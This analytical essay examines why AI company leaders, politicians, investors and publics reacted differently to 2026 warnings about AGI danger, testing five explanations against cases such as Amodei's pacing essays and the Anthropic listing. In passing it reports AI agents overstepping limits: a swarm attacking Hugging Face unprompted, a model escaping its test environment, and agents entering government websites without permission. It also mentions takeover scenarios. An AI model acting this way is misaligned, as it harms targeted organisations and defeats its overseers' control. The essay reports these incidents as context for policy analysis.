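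That would be a remarkable response to a warning about extinction, and it favours the alarming version. These politicians, at least, did not respond by demanding a British AGI programme. One of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond, though such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

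ControlAI gave the briefings, asked for the signatures and reported the results, so it has an incentive to present them as a success. Britain's legislatures have roughly 1,700 members, and those who agreed to a meeting about extinction were probably more open to the idea than those who didn't. A politician also risks little by signing a statement, and may do so because she trusts the people who visited her or because colleagues have signed. A neutral pollster could measure the effect better by briefing a random half of those who accept a meeting, then surveying everyone and comparing the two halves before briefing the rest.

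British politicians also have less reason to hear a warning about AGI as an invitation to race, because few of them can expect their country to beat the United States and China to it. The same briefing in Washington would be a harder test of whether knowing about the danger is enough to discourage racing.

### Warnings that sound like ordinary regulation

Soares thinks politicians in Washington have often missed the warning because the people giving it watered it down. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes advising the drafters of California's Senate Bill 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. By his account, the resulting bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it further, and the governor vetoed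 it.

Soares noticed that national politicians discussed AI regulation as if AI were a normal young industry. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would set America back in its race with China, and JD Vance said that it would protect established companies from newcomers. Soares finds this unsurprising, because someone who thought everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual paperwork. Listeners can reasonably infer from such a modest request that the danger is modest too.

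If Soares is right, politicians can hear an AGI warning and still not learn what the person giving it believes. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material, which gave the official a reason to compete with Iran. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

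A friend of Soares who helped draft the Californian bill drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been even weaker. Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both views, so he relies on reactions to his book, which states the danger bluntly. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time.

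Seven people are too few to represent a profession, and Soares chose whom to ask. He was also promoting the book, and the essay ends by asking readers to order it. By his own account, most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not do so in public. Blunt warnings may persuade some officials without moving them to act.

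Soares also describes an interview Vance gave after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between America and China ends with AI escaping human control. The interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be enslaved to Chinese AI. Some of Soares's friends thought Vance was intent on a suicidal race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance had stopped talking about AI as just another industry.

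People who learn how AI could turn on its makers can reasonably become less eager to build it first or keep worrying about a rival. Karnofsky expected that understanding this danger would give people much less reason to race. Vance had read a long account of it and was still thinking about China. We can't tell from one interview answer how much of the scenario he believed, but knowing about the danger may lead some skeptics to join the race. More evidence that AI can escape control would not answer Vance's question of whether China would stop too.

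## When have elites heard danger and publics heard opportunity?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help solve the problem Vance had raised. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that the companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories wanted an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

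Most of the elites who were alarmed by AI had a lot to gain from it and knew the technology well. Other powerful people heard the same warnings that autumn but refused to slow down, and investors kept putting money in. In South-East Asia, most ordinary people look forward to AI. These cases help to distinguish between the five explanations, because an explanation that fits the usual reactions may not fit the exceptions.

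### The builders ask for brakes

Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that they wanted the ability to brake if necessary, but were not asking anyone to stop. thezvi thinks this wording let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI was much more alarmed, and described a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

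On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman said he agreed and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too.

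The material stakes explanation wrongly predicts that Amodei would look for reasons to dismiss the Hugging Face attack. When Anthropic went public in November, he and his six co-founders owned about 10 percent of it, worth roughly $150 billion according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Yet he listed and rejected the obvious reasons: nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and it was one company's failure. His stake may still lower his estimate of the danger, but he became more worried while his company was booming.

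The exposure explanation fits better, at least the version in which exposure causes alarm. Details of how AI systems were failing changed Amodei's mind, and the people who signed the letter see such failures before almost anyone else. But the signers chose to sign, and colleagues who had seen the same failures may have stayed calm.

The role explanation fits a request for a joint slowdown. People whose jobs reward staying ahead find it hard to slow down alone, so if they are alarmed, they will want everybody to slow down together. The distance explanation predicts less. A founder who expects an enormous gain should accept more risk than a citizen would, but a slowdown that also binds his rivals only postpones that gain. Amodei wrote that developers could coordinate "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

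Amodei told every company to act as if the attack had been its own, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. The perceived control explanation predicts that he would instead have treated the attack as proof that only his rival was careless. But he still believes the risks can be controlled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) recalled rejecting the idea that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the right choices could make the risks very small. The managers in March and Shapira's review distinguished taking risks from gambling in much the same way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice if it couldn't.

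### What the companies paused, released and raised

OpenAI paused training more than once. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a real competitive cost (*ChatGPT Turns 4*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). At the start of December, it was still unclear whether that pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

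The September pause came after OpenAI's agents repeatedly got into government websites without permission. Any company might stop to deal with that, even if nobody there feared extinction. Altman also put off OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, saying the company needed to focus on safety. But according to The Paypers, OpenAI was still seeking money in October, moving quickly to secure private investors before Anthropic's listing.

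The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. The company says no accident prompted the delay. In the meantime, it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones.

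Critics were unimpressed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that no outsider can check when the training was due to start, and that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models ten days before its listing. But the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

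It was also partial, because smaller-scale research continued (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). The mathematician Häggström called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts improving itself, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks.

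Anthropic may have made its biggest sacrifice before either essay. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei claims the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. He is willing to wait only between a sixth and a quarter as long if his company acts alone. A racer would behave this way, since caution is less likely to put him behind when his rivals must be cautious too. But a gambler who wanted to look responsible could also accept a short delay and ask for a long one that Congress may never impose.

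Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from its listing and a private placement, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed stopping development. OpenAI published a plan for limits on superintelligence the same day as Amodei's second essay, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan gives governments no specific role and names nobody to check that companies comply.

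The companies kept building, as four of the five explanations predict, so this hardly helps to choose among those four. The exposure explanation predicts the opposite, because if understanding how AI fails were enough to put people off building it, these people would have stopped.

### Elites who heard the same warnings and refused

Mark Zuckerberg indicated in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's decision to delay a model called Muse over safety and security concerns.

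Zuckerberg has much the same job as Altman and at least as large a stake in AI, so neither role nor material stakes can explain why the two men disagreed. He could have learned about the danger from his own staff, since Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July letter. Perceived control explains more of the disagreement, because if Zuckerberg trusts Meta to hold back a dangerous model on its own, he will see less need for limits that bind everyone.

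Altman's and Zuckerberg's positions in the race may matter too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Slowing everyone down could keep those two companies in front, so Altman has less to lose from a slowdown than Zuckerberg does. On this view, both men want to be first, and they disagree about slowing down because only Altman is close.

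Elon Musk seems to contradict this, because his company xAI is also behind, yet he wrote that "Dario is right". But he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Agreeing on those terms would require him to change little.

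China's leaders reacted like Zuckerberg, but with more hostility. Mint's *US market crash* reports that Beijing dismissed the calls to slow down as "fearmongering", and Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times* calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei does want the United States to keep its controls on exports to China. When a warning comes from someone who wants to keep China behind, its government will naturally suspect his motives.

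President Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios. He later said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Alberto cites a third remark, "whoever wins AI wins".

The first remark closely fits the perceived control explanation. Trump was offering himself as the safeguard, and a leader who believes he can handle whatever happens won't want rules that would slow him down. The remark about winning fits the role explanation, since a president has to answer for losing to China. It also fits the distance explanation, because the head of a leading country can hope to share in a victory that few citizens will notice. There is little evidence for the other two explanations in his case. Nobody has shown that he stood to gain personally from AI, and it's unclear how much anyone had told him about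 the ways it can fail.

Trump acted more cautiously than he spoke. By the end of September his government had announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and an accord with AI companies that recommended steps like Amodei's evaluators. But in November he was still citing China as a reason to build, and Amodei was still asking for a federal law to limit the pace. A country racing to build AI can readily accept a hotline because it reduces the danger without requiring the country to slow down.

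### Investors

Chip companies' shares fell on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure* reports that one fund of chip shares lost 5.3 percent, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 0.5 percent. Nvidia fell about 3 percent.

But other technology shares rose. By mid-morning Meta and Alphabet were each up about 2 percent, and three large software companies were up between 3 and 4 percent, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) interpreted the pattern as investors separating the companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. If so, investors heard news about budgets, and were selling the companies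 that a slowdown would hurt and buying the ones it would help.

Investors had other news besides the essay that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that oil prices were rising, bond yields were high and traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates within days. These conditions would depress most shares, but they don't easily explain why Nvidia fell while Meta rose.

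Suppose, to take the strongest case, that the calls for a slowdown caused the whole 4.8-point difference between the chip fund and the S&P 500. If investors thought a real slowdown would cut chip companies' value by 30 percent (an invented figure), they would now consider a slowdown 16 percentage points more likely (4.8 divided by 30). That would be a large change in what they expected companies to do, but it wouldn't show whether they had become more afraid of AI.

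Share prices could hardly show fear of extinction, because selling shares is no protection against it. Giuseppe Sette of the firm Reflexivity, quoted by Asianet Newsable, supposed that something had frightened the executives and had probably been stopped "just before disaster struck". He still expected no major slowdown, because China was in the race, so he could be right about the danger and have no reason to sell shares.

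Investors had apparently taken the summer's accidents more calmly. Reuters reported that morning that the main index of chip shares was down about 6 percent and heading for its worst day since 1 July. The index had therefore not fallen that far on any day in between, although OpenAI disclosed in those weeks that its models had escaped and hacked another company. This comparison would miss a gradual decline, and good news about profits might have softened investors' reaction.

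Anthropic's listing on 19 November is a more direct test of whether people would invest in a company that says its technology could be catastrophic. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than anyone could oversee it. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to a PitchBook analyst quoted by The National. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, while the wider market fell more than 2 percent.

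In early October, however, prospective buyers had thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion, and they paid a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The Paypers links the lower estimates to a briefing on Anthropic's finances and a 6.4 percent fall in technology shares on 5 November. None of this shows how the warnings affected the price. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the company's quarterly revenue had also grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Such growth would attract buyers to almost any company.

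The shares dipped below their original price the following week, then rose about 8 percent early on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that a major index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that investors welcome caution.

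Material stakes, distance and role explain investors' willingness to keep funding AI equally well. Investors may disbelieve the warnings, accept the risk for the gain, or have a job in which harm to other people doesn't count. Just Capital found that investors had grown more worried about safety earlier in the year, which is some evidence against disbelief. Perceived control explains little here, because a shareholder who owns a tiny part of Anthropic can't imagine that she controls it.

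### Publics that look forward to AI

The 2026 edition of the AI Index, a yearly collection of data from Stanford University, found that South-East Asian countries were the most positive about AI. In the 2025 edition, 80 percent of people in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand already thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

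Those figures come from online surveys by the polling company Ipsos. It cautions that its respondents in countries such as Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole, so part of the contrast may reflect who was surveyed. The question also concerned products and services, so someone in Jakarta could answer favorably because she likes her translation app, without ever having heard a warning about AGI.

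The optimism may come from how much people expect to gain. By Charles Jones's formula, someone who spends $10,000 a year should accept up to a 57 percent chance of death in return for unlimited wealth, four times the risk an average American should accept. The formula breaks down for the very poor, because it implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death. But it is right that poorer people have more to gain, since a machine that can diagnose illness would help most where there are too few doctors.

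But Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, and its people are also much more positive than Americans. Within the United States, richer people are more hopeful, at least about their jobs. Perhaps people's attitudes depend on whether they expect to share in growth. Singaporean and Vietnamese workers have seen new technology arrive along with rising wages, while many Americans associate it with lost factory jobs and rich shareholders. That would support the part of the distance explanation about who shares in the gains. The part about who can build AGI is weaker, because hardly anyone in South-East Asia can build it either, and this doesn't seem to have left them thinking only about the danger.

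Trust in government may also matter. According to the 2026 AI Index, Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI less than people in any other country surveyed trusted theirs. People who have no control over AI themselves might still feel safe if they think competent officials do, which would be a second-hand form of perceived control.

Trust may explain why Indonesians and Americans differ on AI, but it can't explain the split between American elites and the American public. The experts Pew surveyed mostly shared the public's distrust of the government on AI, but they were far more optimistic about the technology.

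The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with AI makes people more comfortable with it. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by Nicole Gillespie and her colleagues for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, about half of the respondents in emerging economies said they had had some training in AI, compared with about a third in advanced ones. This suggests that familiarity does make people more comfortable. However, Stephanie Tully and her colleagues found that people who understood less about AI were more willing to use it. The two findings could both be true if people who have taken a short course feel knowledgeable without learning much about how AI works.

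Neither result shows how much people in South-East Asia have heard about the danger. Most of the well-known warnings came from people in America and Britain, writing in English. If the warnings haven't reached many Indonesians, we can't infer from their optimism how they would react to them. To find out, someone would have to give the same warning to people in Jakarta and Chicago and see whether the gap between them narrowed.

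### The explanations against the cases

In the table, "predicted" means someone who knew only the explanation and the people's circumstances would have expected their reaction. "Not predicted" means that person would have expected the opposite reaction, and "silent" means the explanation gives no clear answer. "Exposure" means the alarming version. An asterisk means the mark is disputed.

| What happened | Material stakes | Distance from the prize | Role | Perceived control | Exposure |
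|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders called for a slowdown | Not predicted | Silent* | Predicted* | Not predicted* | Predicted |
| Their companies carried on building | Predicted* | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Not predicted |
| Zuckerberg refused when Altman agreed | Silent | Predicted* | Silent | Predicted* | Silent |
| Trump refused to brake | Silent | Predicted | Predicted* | Predicted | Silent |
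| Investors kept funding AI | Predicted* | Predicted | Predicted | Silent | Silent |
| South-East Asian publics are optimistic | Silent | Predicted* | Silent | Not predicted* | Silent* |

- Company leaders, distance: they had the most to gain from pressing ahead, but a slowdown that bound their rivals would have cost them little of it.
- Company leaders, role: a chief executive's job is to win, so the prediction holds only because they asked for everyone to slow down together.
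- Company leaders, perceived control: Amodei took a rival's accident as a warning about his own company, though he still believes that careful builders can make the risk very small.
- Companies carrying on, material stakes: the explanation predicts that they would build because they had stopped worrying, and their leaders say they are worried.
- Zuckerberg, distance: the mark assumes that he refused because a slowdown would keep Meta behind, and Musk, who is also behind, agreed at least in words.
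- Zuckerberg, perceived control: the mark rests on one remark about Meta's own delay, which he may have cited only to deflect criticism.
- Trump, role: a president also has to answer for catastrophes, and RAND's players gave conflicting advice although they all had the same job.
- Investors, material stakes: they kept funding AI, as predicted, but their growing concern about safety suggests that they had not talked themselves out of the danger.
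- South-East Asian publics, distance: high hopes of gain fit the explanation, but these publics are no more able to build AGI than Americans are.
- South-East Asian publics, perceived control: people with no say over AI should find it frightening, unless trusting the government makes up for having no say themselves.
- South-East Asian publics, exposure: they would fit the explanation if they had heard little about how AI could fail, but nobody has measured what they have heard.
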